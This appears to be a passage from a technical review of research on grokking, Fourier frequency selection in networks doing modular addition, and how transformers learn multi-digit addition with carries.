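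Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers that added modulo 113. They isolated memorisation by training networks on random answers, which have no pattern to generalise. For the generalising circuit, they used large training sets and kept only networks whose logits came almost entirely from the expected waves. As predicted, memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach a given logit as the training set grew, while generalising networks did not. But efficiency varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

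Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network could "ungrok". They trained networks on all the sums until the networks added perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. The change was sharp, and it happened at nearly the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. This is the best evidence for the theory, because they predicted an effect that they believed nobody had reported. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new examples, but here the only change was the removal of examples.

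Near the critical size, the two solutions should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 sums, and at least six settled at middling test accuracy. The researchers call this semi-grokking. It is weaker evidence for the theory because the theory allows such mixtures but does not require them. The researchers also suspect that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training.

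### Whether weight decay is necessary

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, because networks can grok without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent also has a bias towards efficient circuits, which adds to the similar bias from weight decay. This would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker, but they did not test the idea.

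Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace such failures to rounding errors. Once a network gets all its training sums right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up every logit by the same factor, which makes it more confident without changing any answer. Eventually, the right answer's logit leads by so much (roughly 16 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic) that the computer rounds the other answers' contribution to the loss to zero. The loss is then exactly zero, the right answer no longer produces a training signal, and learning stalls.

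The researchers tested this by replacing the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly, which avoids the rounding problem. Networks trained on 40% of the sums modulo 113 then grokked without regularisation, while their weight norm increased substantially. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports networks that grokked modular addition and subtraction without weight decay while their weight norm kept rising.

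These results are strongest against theories in which the weights have to shrink. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed in *Omnigrok* that training loss is low at any sufficiently large weight norm, while test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights would fit its training data quickly but generalise only after its norm fell. By controlling the norm, they could remove grokking from algorithmic tasks and produce it in tasks with images, language and molecules. The norm therefore clearly affects the delay before generalisation, but the earlier results show that grokking does not require the norm to fall.

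This objection applies less to circuit efficiency, because it compares the norms two solutions need to produce the same logits. Without weight decay, the logits can keep growing, so the total norm can rise even while the network moves to a more efficient solution. In Prieto and colleagues' account, however, weight decay keeps the logits small enough for learning to continue, whether or not it also favours one circuit over another. Their account does not by itself explain ungrokking, in which a network that already generalises goes back to memorising. Weight decay may well both keep the logits small and favour the more efficient circuit.

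Researchers still disagree about the role of weight decay. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a threshold that determines whether the Fourier structure forms in two-layer networks. This may hold for the networks in that study, but it is hard to extend to every network because some grok without any weight decay.

### Why the generalising solution comes late

Varma and colleagues assume that the generalising circuit is slow to learn but do not explain why. Prieto and colleagues argue that it is slow because, once a network has fitted its training sums, most of each update scales up the logits and little of it changes how the network computes its answers. When they removed the scaling part from each update, networks generalised quickly, without the long period of overfitting.

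The format of the inputs also affects the delay. In most of these experiments, each number has its own input, so a network for addition modulo 113 has 113 inputs per operand. Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, which makes the sums harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together. The delay therefore depends on both the training algorithm and how easily the network can memorise its data.

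Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, studied which part of the network develops late. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 31 and examined steps 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had fixed beforehand. Throughout this window, every network got all its training sums right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, but accuracy on held-out sums rose from zero to above 90%.

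At intervals, the researchers also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activity, using only the training sums, and tested it on the others. It reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did. The hidden layer therefore already contained the information needed to solve unseen sums, and part of the delay came from the network's output layer still learning to use it.

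Over the same window, the share of the variation in hidden activity that depended only on a+b grew from about 2% to 12%. An ideal network with squaring neurons would reach only 40%, because squaring also produces waves that don't depend only on a+b. These runs show that a network can keep building an adder while its training loss is flat. The timing may differ under standard training, because these runs used steps of fixed length however small the gradient.

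### Memorising with the same frequencies

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a different picture from the coexistence premise, which suggests that there are two separate circuits and one replaces the other. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on 75% of the 529 sums modulo 23, with a weight decay of 2.0. At each stage, they measured the weight norm and how far each neuron had concentrated on one frequency. They also checked whether the phase of each neuron's output wave was twice that of its input wave, which is Gromov's phase condition for a neuron that uses the same input wave for both numbers.

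They divide training into three stages, according to the balance between lowering the loss and weight decay:

1. In the memorisation stage, lowering the loss dominates. The norm rises quickly, and all the frequencies in a neuron grow, at different rates. The result is a distorted version of the Fourier solution, which fits the training sums but fails on new ones.
2. In the first generalisation stage, both forces matter. The norm is still rising, and the strongest frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay prunes the others. Test loss drops sharply.
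3. The second generalisation stage begins at around step 10,000. Weight decay now dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to perfect.

On this account, the network memorises and adds using waves in the same neurons, and it stops memorising as the surplus frequencies disappear. It doesn't build a separate adder and then discard a memorised table. This fits the assumption behind excluded loss that memorised answers are spread over many frequencies. Memorisation and addition are then less literally two competing circuits, though a clean set of waves could still be more efficient than a distorted one.

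The stages He and colleagues describe don't line up exactly with Nanda and colleagues' phases. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the norm was already falling during circuit formation, and test loss dropped suddenly during cleanup, when the norm was falling fastest. In He and colleagues' network, test loss dropped while the norm was still rising. The two studies used different architectures, moduli and amounts of data, and it isn't clear which difference is responsible, but a falling norm is not a reliable sign that the circuit has started to generalise.

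He and colleagues also found that the network memorised some training pairs before others. It first learned pairs that appeared in the training set both ways round, such as 5+4 and 4+5. Meanwhile, its accuracy on training pairs that appeared only one way round fell to zero, and it learned these later. Test accuracy also fell, from about 5% to zero. The network's design helps explain this fall, because it adds the two inputs together before doing anything else and so always gives 5+4 and 4+5 the same answer. If 4+5 is in the training set and 5+4 is held out, the network gets both wrong while its accuracy on one-way pairs is zero.

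This also makes the test scores harder to interpret. When a random 75% of the sums are in the training set, about 95 of the 132 held-out sums will be reversals of training sums, which the network can get right by memorising. He and colleagues therefore separated these from the sums that were unseen in either order. The network failed completely on the unseen sums until it began to generalise.

### Grokking without a neural network

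All the explanations so far concern neural networks trained by gradient descent. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested whether grokking needs either, using an algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine. It is based on a kernel machine, which predicts the answer to a new input from its similarity to the training examples. An ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed measure of similarity. The Recursive Feature Machine repeatedly adjusts it in three steps:

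1. It solves directly for the kernel machine that fits the training data exactly.
2. It measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in each input and in each pair of inputs, averaged over the training data. This gives a table called the average gradient outer product.
3. It uses the square root of this matrix to define a new measure of similarity, then fits a new kernel machine from scratch.

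The researchers ran this on addition and three other operations modulo 61. Training loss was zero in every round because each fit was exact. Test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly changed for about the first eight rounds. Test accuracy then rose sharply to 100%.

The matrix's blocks had been steadily becoming circulant from the start, which means that each row was getting closer to being the row above shifted by one place. In a circulant block, the entry that links a to b depends only on a−b or, in the mirrored form, only on a+b. A block's measured distance from this pattern fell nearly linearly over the first ten rounds. Like the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the kernel machine made gradual progress that its accuracy did not show.

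The circulant pattern also links the kernel machine to the Fourier algorithm, because a circulant matrix rewritten in terms of waves becomes one independent number per frequency. Mallinar and colleagues proved that kernel machines with suitable circulant matrices compute modular sums in the same way as the Fourier algorithm. The proof assumes that the training data include every sum and that each possible answer has its own matrix, so it only partly explains how the machine generalises from a subset of them.

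These experiments show that a sudden jump after hidden progress does not require neurons, gradient descent, weight decay or a falling training loss. It also does not require removing an old memorised solution, since the algorithm fits a new predictor in every round and carries over only the matrix. However, the algorithm still has some preference for small norms, because an exact kernel fit of this kind is the smallest-norm function that passes through the training data, although the norm used changes from round to round.

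Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, had already found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, another method based on similarity. They suggest that it may occur in any model where complexity and error guide the search for a solution. This condition is much broader than competition between two circuits, and circuit efficiency may be one way neural networks meet it.

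The kernel experiments also help identify the slow step in neural networks. Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix before training a network on 17.5% of the sums. The network reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs, with little delay, while a network with ordinary inputs had not done so after 3,000. Much of the usual delay is therefore the time the network takes to learn a suitable representation of the numbers. A random circulant matrix generally contains every frequency, so a model can generalise without narrowing its representation to a few frequencies, although the transformers of Nanda and colleagues did narrow theirs.

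## Why only a few frequencies survive training

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied could have added modulo 113 with any of 56 frequencies, but it ended up using five. The task gives no reason to prefer those five. When the modulus p is prime, multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant keeps all the sums correct and turns waves of one frequency into waves of another. For example, doubling every number modulo 7 turns 5+4=2 into 3+1=4, which is also true. If the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, the choice of frequencies must come from something random, such as the initial weights or the selection of training sums.

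Frequencies can drop out of individual neurons or out of the whole network. A neuron's weights start as a mixture of waves of every frequency and usually end up close to a single wave. A frequency drops out of the network only if every neuron loses it, which doesn't have to happen. When He and colleagues trained a network on all the sums modulo 23, each of its 512 neurons ended up with a single frequency, but together they still used all 11 possible frequencies.

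Something must therefore push the transformer's neurons towards the same five frequencies, since independent selection in each neuron can't explain why there are so few. If each of the 512 MLP neurons had ended up with a random frequency regardless of the others, there would have been a better than 99% chance of finding all 56 frequencies somewhere in the network.

### Tracking the circles in an embedding

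*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies selection across the whole network. Its networks add modulo 59, so 29 frequencies are possible. A trainable embedding table gives each number a 128-entry vector, and the vectors for a and b pass together through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The networks were trained on 80% of the sums with a strong weight decay of 0.5.

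To follow each circle through training, they computed

F_k = Σ e^(−2πikn/p) E_n, summed over the numbers n from 0 to p−1,

where E_n is the embedding vector of n. The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so F_k measures how closely the embeddings follow a wave of frequency k. The squared length of F_k is the frequency's signal. A random embedding contains all 29 circles with similar signals, which typically differ from their average by only about 9% with vectors of this size. During training, three to five signals separated from the rest, and the others fell almost to zero.

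Frequencies with a high initial signal were more likely to survive. Ding and colleagues took ten initial embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other weights and the training sums. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85. This figure describes averages over many runs, and a frequency with a high initial signal could still disappear in a single run. The researchers also changed the signal of one frequency before training. That frequency survived almost every time when they raised its signal far above the others, and rarely when they made its signal much weaker. This is better evidence than the correlation that the initial signal affects survival, because they changed only the signal.

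Frequencies also survived more often if their signals grew more, or shrank less, in the first four training steps. A linear classifier that used the initial signal and this early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But unless the researchers balanced the two groups, predicting that every frequency will disappear would be right 83% to 90% of the time, because only three to five of the 29 survive.

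Ding and colleagues also tested whether a network could work with fewer circles if it started with the right ones. They first trained a network normally and identified its two strongest final frequencies. They then removed all other frequencies from the initial embedding and trained again. The network reached a very low loss with just those two circles, and did so faster than the original network. When they kept two random frequencies instead, the network had trouble learning and ended with at least three circles. When they kept only the strongest final frequency, other circles grew back from zero and the network ended with four. A frequency's initial signal therefore affects its chance of surviving but doesn't determine whether it survives, because a circle can form even without an initial signal.

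The number of surviving frequencies also depends on the size of the network and the training settings. More frequencies survived when the modulus was larger and when the embedding vectors had more entries. Ding and colleagues compare the embedding's size to the resources of an ecosystem. Stronger weight decay left fewer frequencies. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the networks did not generalise.

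The researchers then tried to describe how the circles affect one another. They started from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for populations of predators and prey. These equations contain products of pairs of populations, which gave the model so many free coefficients that it overfitted and its predicted curves became unstable. A linear version worked better:

dx_i/dt = Σ a_ij x_j + b_i, summed over the circles j

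Here x_i is the signal of circle i, and a_ij is the effect of circle j on its growth. A positive coefficient suggests that circle j helps circle i, and a negative one suggests that they compete. Ding and colleagues found both kinds. They fitted the equations to the first 1,000 steps, because weight decay causes almost all the change after that. The equations still fit well when they used a method that sets most of the coefficients to zero.

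A full set of these equations for 29 circles has 870 coefficients, which researchers can estimate only from how the signals changed in a run that has already happened. Many signals fall together, so a coefficient may link two circles that have no direct effect on each other. The equations show that the early changes follow a simple pattern, but they don't explain why.

### How one frequency takes over a neuron

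He et al. use the training process to derive equations for how frequencies are selected within a neuron. Their network has one hidden layer and no embedding table, and the theory assumes that each neuron squares its summed input. For a given frequency, α is the size of the wave in the neuron's input weights, which are the same for both numbers, and β is the size of the wave in its output weights. The waves' phases are φ and ψ, respectively, and the misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ. When D is zero, the neuron meets Gromov's phase condition and raises the score of the right answer.

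If the initial weights are very small, the network at first gives every answer almost the same probability. Lowering the loss then amounts to raising the right answer's score above the average score. Each frequency in a neuron contributes to this in proportion to α²β cos D, with α squared because the neuron squares its input. Training changes α and β according to how much each affects the contribution, which gives

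dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

(The main text of the paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its appendix has the plus sign that the derivation requires.)

The first two equations make large waves grow faster than small ones, and well-aligned waves grow faster than misaligned ones. The third moves the misalignment D towards zero, and does so faster as the waves get larger. When D is above 90°, its cosine is negative, so the wave shrinks until D falls below 90° and then starts to grow. No equation contains the size of any other frequency, so at this stage each frequency grows independently of the others.

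He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. Each frequency's ticket is its initial wave sizes and its initial misalignment, which is the distance from D to zero in whichever direction is shorter. They prove that if all the waves in a neuron start at the same size, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment very probably comes to dominate.

A simplified case shows why the race is so uneven. Suppose that α and β stay equal and that D never changes. The first equation becomes dα/dt = 2pα² cos D, and its solution is

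α(t) = α₀ / (1 − 2pα₀t cos D)

This goes to infinity at time 1/(2pα₀ cos D). If 11 frequencies have random misalignments between 0° and 180°, the smallest misalignment is 15° on average and the next smallest is 30°. For p=23 and a starting size of 0.02, two frequencies with these misalignments grow as follows.

| Time | α when D = 15° | α when D = 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
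| 1.0 | 0.180 | 0.098 |
| 1.1 | 0.890 | 0.162 |

The better-aligned frequency grows to infinity at time 1.13 and the other at time 1.26. Their cosines differ by only about 10%, and their sizes are almost the same for the first half of this period. But growth speeds up so much near the end that a small difference in size becomes a large one.

Holding D fixed exaggerates the first frequency's lead, because in the full equations the second becomes better aligned as it grows. When the first frequency reaches 1, the second has reached 0.16 with D fixed, but 0.61 when all three equations are solved together. If both start at 0.002 instead of 0.02, the latter figure drops to 0.13. One frequency therefore clearly dominates only if the weights start very small, as He and colleagues assume. The equations also stop being accurate once the weights are large enough for the network to favour particular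 answers.

In the experiments with small random weights, the winning frequency typically began with a fairly large wave and a small misalignment. Squaring caused problems in practice because a few neurons that happened to start well aligned grew much faster than the rest and dominated the output. ReLU neurons trained more reliably. When they started with a single frequency, they mostly kept it but also picked up weak waves at multiples of it, such as, in the input weights, three and five times the original frequency.

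Each neuron starts with its own random weights, so different neurons end up with different frequencies. In a network with 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, about 47 neurons would settle on each frequency. The lottery can therefore explain why a neuron ends up with one frequency, but on its own it doesn't explain why any frequency would disappear from a network of this size.

### Which frequencies give the largest margin

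Another approach is to ignore the course of training and work out which final weights would be best. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all sums, between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one. Larger weights give a larger margin, so a fair comparison is between networks whose weights have the same norm. An earlier theorem shows that, as the penalty on the weights approaches zero, the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the largest possible margin.

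*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the conditions that weights must meet to reach the largest margin in a network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons. If the network has at least 4(p−1) neurons and the training data include every sum, each neuron that contributes must use a single frequency, and every frequency must appear in at least one neuron. The phases must also satisfy Gromov's condition. Weights that don't form such clean waves can also get every sum right, but with a smaller margin.

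Neurons end up with one frequency because splitting their weight between frequencies reduces their effect on the margin. A neuron has three sets of weights, one for each input number and one for the output. Its average effect on the margin is a sum over frequencies, where each frequency contributes the product of its wave sizes in the three sets. Suppose a neuron with all its weight in one frequency has an effect of 1. If it splits the same total of squared weights equally between two frequencies, each frequency contributes about 0.35, for a total of about 0.71.

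The network as a whole still needs every frequency to reach the largest margin, because the margin depends on the highest wrong score. All the wrong answers must therefore score equally low, as they do modulo 7 when all three frequencies contribute equally.

This result depends on an unusual norm. Morwani and colleagues cube the length of each neuron's weight vector and add up the cubes. With squaring neurons, spreading the output over more neurons doesn't increase this norm. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights instead, and a rough calculation suggests that this can favour fewer frequencies in deeper networks. In a ReLU network, a frequency's output is roughly the product of its wave sizes in successive layers of weights. With two layers, the squared weights for an output of c must sum to at least 2c, so the minimum is the same for one frequency with output c as for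 two with c/2 each. A trainable embedding table adds a third layer. The minimum is then 3c^(2/3), and splitting the output between two frequencies raises it by 26%.

The calculation leaves out the benefit of having several frequencies, so it can't predict how many will survive. But it may help explain why McCracken and colleagues found fewer frequencies in networks with an embedding table or a second hidden layer. It also fits Ding and colleagues' finding that stronger weight decay leaves fewer circles.

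Morwani and colleagues tested their theory on addition modulo 71. Networks with squaring activations, trained with the special norm, approached the predicted margin. Their neurons each used almost only one frequency, and every frequency was present. The theory's description of single neurons also held approximately in a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, which the proof does not cover. The strongest frequency in a typical neuron there accounted for about 90% of the power in its input weights.

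He et al. connect the margin theory, which describes where training should end up, to the lottery, which describes how neurons could start moving there. While the weights are very small, lowering the cross-entropy loss is nearly equivalent to raising the average margin, so the lottery already favours the kind of neuron that the margin theory predicts.

### The order in which frequencies appear

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, offer a theory of when each frequency appears. It applies to networks with one hidden layer that start with very small weights and train on squared error. The theory divides the neurons into dormant ones, which are still too small to affect the output, and active ones. Training then alternates between two steps:

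1. Each dormant neuron adjusts its weights to match the error that remains, while the loss hardly changes. Eventually one neuron grows large enough to become active.
2. The active neurons adjust together to reduce the loss, which drops sharply. This changes the remaining error, and the dormant neurons start adjusting to the new one.

For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues use squaring neurons and a more general kind of input. They take a fixed list of p values and represent each number n by that list shifted n places. Given the lists for a and b, the network has to output the list for a+b. The list is a mixture of waves of different frequencies, some of which may be stronger than others. Their theory predicts that the network learns the frequencies in order of strength, starting with the strongest. In a test with p=20, the list contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths of 10, 5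 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order.

The minimum wait before a group of neurons becomes active is inversely proportional to the cube of the frequency's strength. If everything else is equal, halving the strength makes the minimum wait eight times as long.

The usual format has a separate input for each number, so each number is represented by a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. This list contains every frequency at equal strength, so the theory predicts no particular order, and the random initial weights have to break the tie, as they do in the lottery. A random embedding table like the one Ding and colleagues used contains some frequencies more strongly than others. Their finding that stronger initial signals tend to survive resembles the order Kunin and colleagues predict, but the theory doesn't cover the networks Ding and colleagues studied, where the table changes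 during training.

The theory also predicts that the network learns frequencies in a certain order and, with at least 3p neurons, eventually learns every frequency in the input. A narrower network could run out of dormant neurons before it learns the weaker ones.

### Whether these accounts apply to transformers

All three theories concern networks with one hidden layer that train on every possible sum. They explain frequency selection within neurons more clearly than across the network.

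| Account | Kind of network | Other conditions | Frequencies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Trainable embedding and two hidden layers | Experiments with 80% of the sums and strong weight decay | Three to five of 29 |
| He and colleagues | Squaring neurons in the proofs, ReLU in most experiments | Very small initial weights, and proofs only for early training | All, with enough neurons |
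| Morwani and colleagues | At least 4(p−1) squaring neurons | A special norm, and training that finds the best weights | All |
| Kunin and colleagues | At least 3p squaring neurons | Very small initial weights and squared error | All that the input contains |

None of these theories covers a transformer that does modular addition. Kunin and colleagues apply theirs to a simplified transformer that has only linear attention and learns to fit a straight-line relationship to examples in its input. Its attention heads learn the main directions of variation in the data one at a time, starting with the largest. This shows that a model with attention can learn in steps, but this model has no MLP layer and does not need Fourier features. Morwani and colleagues designed their theory to explain what Nanda and colleagues had seen in a transformer. They suggest, based on experiments, that it may also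 apply to other architectures, but they did not prove this.

A transformer differs from these networks in ways that could affect which frequencies survive. All its attention heads and neurons depend on the same embedding table, so a frequency that becomes strong in the table is available to all of them. Attention can also multiply waves of some frequencies before they reach the MLP layer. A direct test would be to strengthen one frequency in a transformer's initial embedding, as Ding and colleagues did in their networks, and see whether it survives more often.

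## How networks learn to carry across several digits

In modular addition, each number is a single token and nothing carries. Networks that add longer numbers usually read and write one digit per token, so each column of digits becomes a small modular sum. The network must also handle carries between columns. In 37+48, the units column gives 5, because 7+8 is 5 modulo 10, and a 1 carries to the tens column.

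A carry can travel through many columns. 55555+44444 is 99999, with no carries, but 55555+44445 is 100000. The units column produces a carry, and every other column adds up to 9, so the carry makes each of them 10 and passes to the next. Changing one digit of the question has changed every digit of the answer. Most networks write the highest digit first, so they must work out the whole chain of carries before they write anything. Such long chains are also rare in training. With random five-digit numbers, a carry runs from the units through all four higher columns in only about one sum in 22,000.

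### Five sub-tasks and a one-layer network

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, divided addition into five sub-tasks:

- Base Add adds the two digits in a column and ignores carries, so 7+8 gives 5.
- Make Carry 1 checks whether the two digits add up to 10 or more.
- Make Sum 9 checks whether they add up to exactly 9.
- Use Carry 1 adds the carry from the column to the right.
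- Use Sum 9 passes a carry on through a column that adds up to 9.

Quirke and Barez then trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. Training covered about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so the model could not have memorised most of the answers. The model computes each digit of the answer one step before writing it. For the thousands digit, one head does Base Add on the thousands column. A second detects whether the hundreds column produces a carry, adds up to 9 or does neither, and the third detects whether the tens column produces a carry. Ablating the Base Add head raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez believe that the MLP layer stores a digit for each of the 60 possible combinations of these results, but they did not test this.

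Three columns are enough to compute the hundreds digit of 45+55=100, which depends on a carry from the units. In 445+555=1000, the thousands digit also depends on a carry from the units, but the network computes it from only the thousands, hundreds and tens. It detects that the hundreds digits add up to 9 and that the tens digits do not produce a carry by themselves, and it misses the carry that passes from the units through the tens. The network was unreliable on such sums, and its loss on them fluctuated throughout training.

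### Resolving a cascade from left to right

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, found that adding more examples of cascading carries to the training data sped up learning but did not lower the final loss. Adding heads to a single-layer model did not help either. The smallest model that clearly did better had two layers with three heads each.

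They then trained and analysed 46 models, nearly all with two or three layers. Sixteen did addition, seven did subtraction and 23 did both, including some that started from the weights of a trained addition model. The researchers altered 60% of the training questions to make rare cases more common, for example by changing digits so that columns added up to 9. Of the 46 models, 29 got fewer than ten of a million test questions wrong. These included 13 of the 15 two-layer addition models, which handled numbers of up to 13 digits. A one-layer model trained for comparison got 12,621 wrong.

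From the accurate models, Quirke and colleagues derived an algorithm that resolves cascades from left to right. It gives each column one of three values:

- 0 if the digits add up to 8 or less, so the column cannot produce a carry.
- 1 if they add up to 10 or more, so it must produce one.
- U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9, so it depends on the column to the right.

In the units column, 9 counts as 0 because nothing can carry into it. To combine a value X with the value Y to its right, the algorithm uses

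TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise.

An uncertain value therefore stays uncertain until the algorithm reaches a column that determines it. The table tracks the carry out of the highest column for two sums.

| Column | 55555+44445 | Carry so far | 52555+43445 | Carry so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thousands | U | U | U | U |
| Thousands | U | U | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | U | U | U | 0 |
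| Tens | U | U | U | 0 |
| Units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether the first sum has a sixth digit depends on all five columns. In the second, 2+3 in the thousands column cannot produce a carry even if one arrives from the right, so the first two columns are enough to show that the answer, 96000, has no sixth digit. Each digit of the answer is then the Base Add result for its column plus the resolved carry from the column to the right, modulo 10. Working from left to right suits a transformer because it receives the digits of the second number in that order, and each one completes a column.

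An automated search found components for every required sub-task in all 27 accurate models that could add, and ablating these components had the expected effects. In one five-digit model, the researchers kept 48 of the 152 components and replaced the rest with their average outputs. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but none when they kept a random set of 48 instead. With a harsher replacement method, the model retained 62% with the original 48, so they are probably not the entire circuit.

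The researchers tested the cascade by activation patching in four models. Changing only the carry that decided an answer digit changed that digit, and control patches that left the carry the same did not. The tidy algorithm resolves every carry by the time it reaches the "=" sign, but the networks computed early only whether each column produced a carry on its own. They resolved the cascade just before writing the digits that depended on it. Several heads delivered the same carry, so disabling any one of them had little effect. The experiments did not show that any single head picks out the column that settles a cascade.

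One five-digit addition model may contain a trace of how its circuit developed. To write the hundreds digit, it computes a simple carry from the tens column, although it has already computed a carry that accounts for cascades. It uses the cascade-aware carry only when the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues think the network learned the simple carry first, which would be enough for about 90% accuracy, and later learned to correct it, though they inferred this order from the finished network.

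### A separate loss curve for each digit

In early experiments with one-layer transformers, the loss on each digit of the answer dropped suddenly at a different point in training. The total loss therefore fell in small steps, six for five-digit addition and 16 for 15-digit addition. The order of the drops varied between runs, though the loss on the first two digits of the answer tended to drop first.

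Quirke and Barez also found a separate curve for each digit. Their network learned the leading digit, which is always 0 or 1, much faster than the others. The units digit, which needs only Base Add, improved quickly once its loss began to fall. The tens digit had the highest loss at the end of training, 0.046, compared with 0.008 or less for every other digit.

The researchers then split the training sums by the sub-tasks they required. For a middle digit, the losses on sums that needed only Base Add and on sums that needed Use Carry 1 started equally high. Both dropped quickly, but the Base Add loss dropped faster. They had expected this order, because a carry is useful only to a network that can already add the digits in a column.

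This shows that the network learned to carry later, but it doesn't show that its original adder grew. In the finished network, Base Add and the carry checks are in different heads, so a second circuit may have formed alongside the first, with the MLP layer combining their outputs. To tell whether the original adder grew or a second circuit formed, the researchers would have had to ablate the same heads at successive checkpoints.

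### Highest digit first

People adding on paper start with the units because each carry affects the column to its left. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers learn the digits in that order. Their main network had six layers, six heads per layer and 10.6 million parameters. They trained it on a million sums of four numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 999, such as 349+102+382+907=1740, and measured the error rate for each digit of the answer throughout training.

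The network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. Another network was trained to write the answer backwards, writing 1740 as 0471, so that it could produce the units before any digit that depended on their carry. It still learned the thousands first and the units last, and it took longer overall to learn than the first network.

The same order appeared in repeats of the backwards version with two other random seeds, and in versions that scrambled the output digits in two further ways or reversed the digits of the inputs. It also appeared in networks with 20 million and 100 million parameters, and in Pythia-1B, a language model already trained on ordinary text. But with two other methods of encoding token positions, the network had not learned the units digit after more than two million steps. In a design that let all the tokens so far attend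 to each other in both directions, the higher digits still improved first, but the units later overtook the tens.

### Why the units digit gives no early signal

Zhao and colleagues explain the order by what a network can learn from each digit alone. If one of two numbers ends in 7 and the other is equally likely to end in any digit, the sum is also equally likely to end in any digit. The same is true if the first number ends in 2 or anything else, so one number's units digit gives no information about the units digit of the sum. With four numbers, even three of the units digits give no information, because the sum is still equally likely to end in any digit, depending on the fourth. A network that has learned to use only some of the units digits therefore predicts the sum's units digit no better than chance.

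The highest digits are different because even one digit of one operand helps predict them. If one of the four numbers is in the 900s, the total is 3,000 or more about 14% of the time, but if that number is below 100, this almost never happens. A network can therefore lower its loss on the thousands digit by using that one digit, and lower it further with each additional operand digit it uses.

Mutual information measures such links as the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. The researchers proved that, for numbers drawn uniformly, an operand's hundreds digit has positive mutual information with the thousands digit of the sum. No single operand digit shares any mutual information with the sum's hundreds, tens or units digit.

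This changes once the carry out of a column is known. Suppose again that one of two numbers ends in 7. If the units column produced a carry, the other number ends in 3 or more, so the sum ends in a digit from 0 to 6. If it did not, the sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. For a number ending in 2, a carry leaves only 0 and 1 as possible endings. The operand's digit has become informative. Conditional mutual information measures this remaining link when a third quantity, here the carry, is already known:

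I(a; e | c) > 0, although I(a; e) = 0

where a is the operand's digit, e is the digit of the sum in the same column and c is the carry out of that column. With two numbers, it comes to about 0.42 bits for the units column, out of the 3.32 bits needed to specify a digit.

The researchers propose that the network first learns the strongest direct link, which gives it the thousands digit. To get that digit right in close cases, it has to represent carries from lower columns. Once it represents a carry, the digits in that carry's column become useful, and learning then moves down the columns. The researchers call this correlational matching because training follows whatever correlations are available at the time, not the steps of a procedure.

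To see whether training matched this account, they estimated the mutual information between the operands and the network's predictions. This estimate rose toward its value in the data for one digit after another, and the loss dropped sharply with each rise. The network's wrong answers also moved closer to the correct total, so it was estimating the size of the sum before it could get every digit right. These measurements fit the account, but they do not show that the network represents a carry.

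Multiplication is a useful check because its units digit, unlike that of addition, has a direct link to the inputs. For example, if one factor ends in 5, the product must end in 0 or 5. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the networks learned the units digit early and the other digits from the highest down. Correlational matching explains why networks learn the units digit early in multiplication and late in addition, whereas a general preference for high digits would explain only the addition result.

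### Removing the thousands digit

If learning the higher digits makes the lower ones learnable, disrupting the higher ones should keep the network from learning the lower ones. Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3 and left the other digits correct. The network still had all the information it needed to compute the hundreds, tens and units. Yet after hundreds of thousands of training steps, its error rate on all three was about 90%, the same as guessing.

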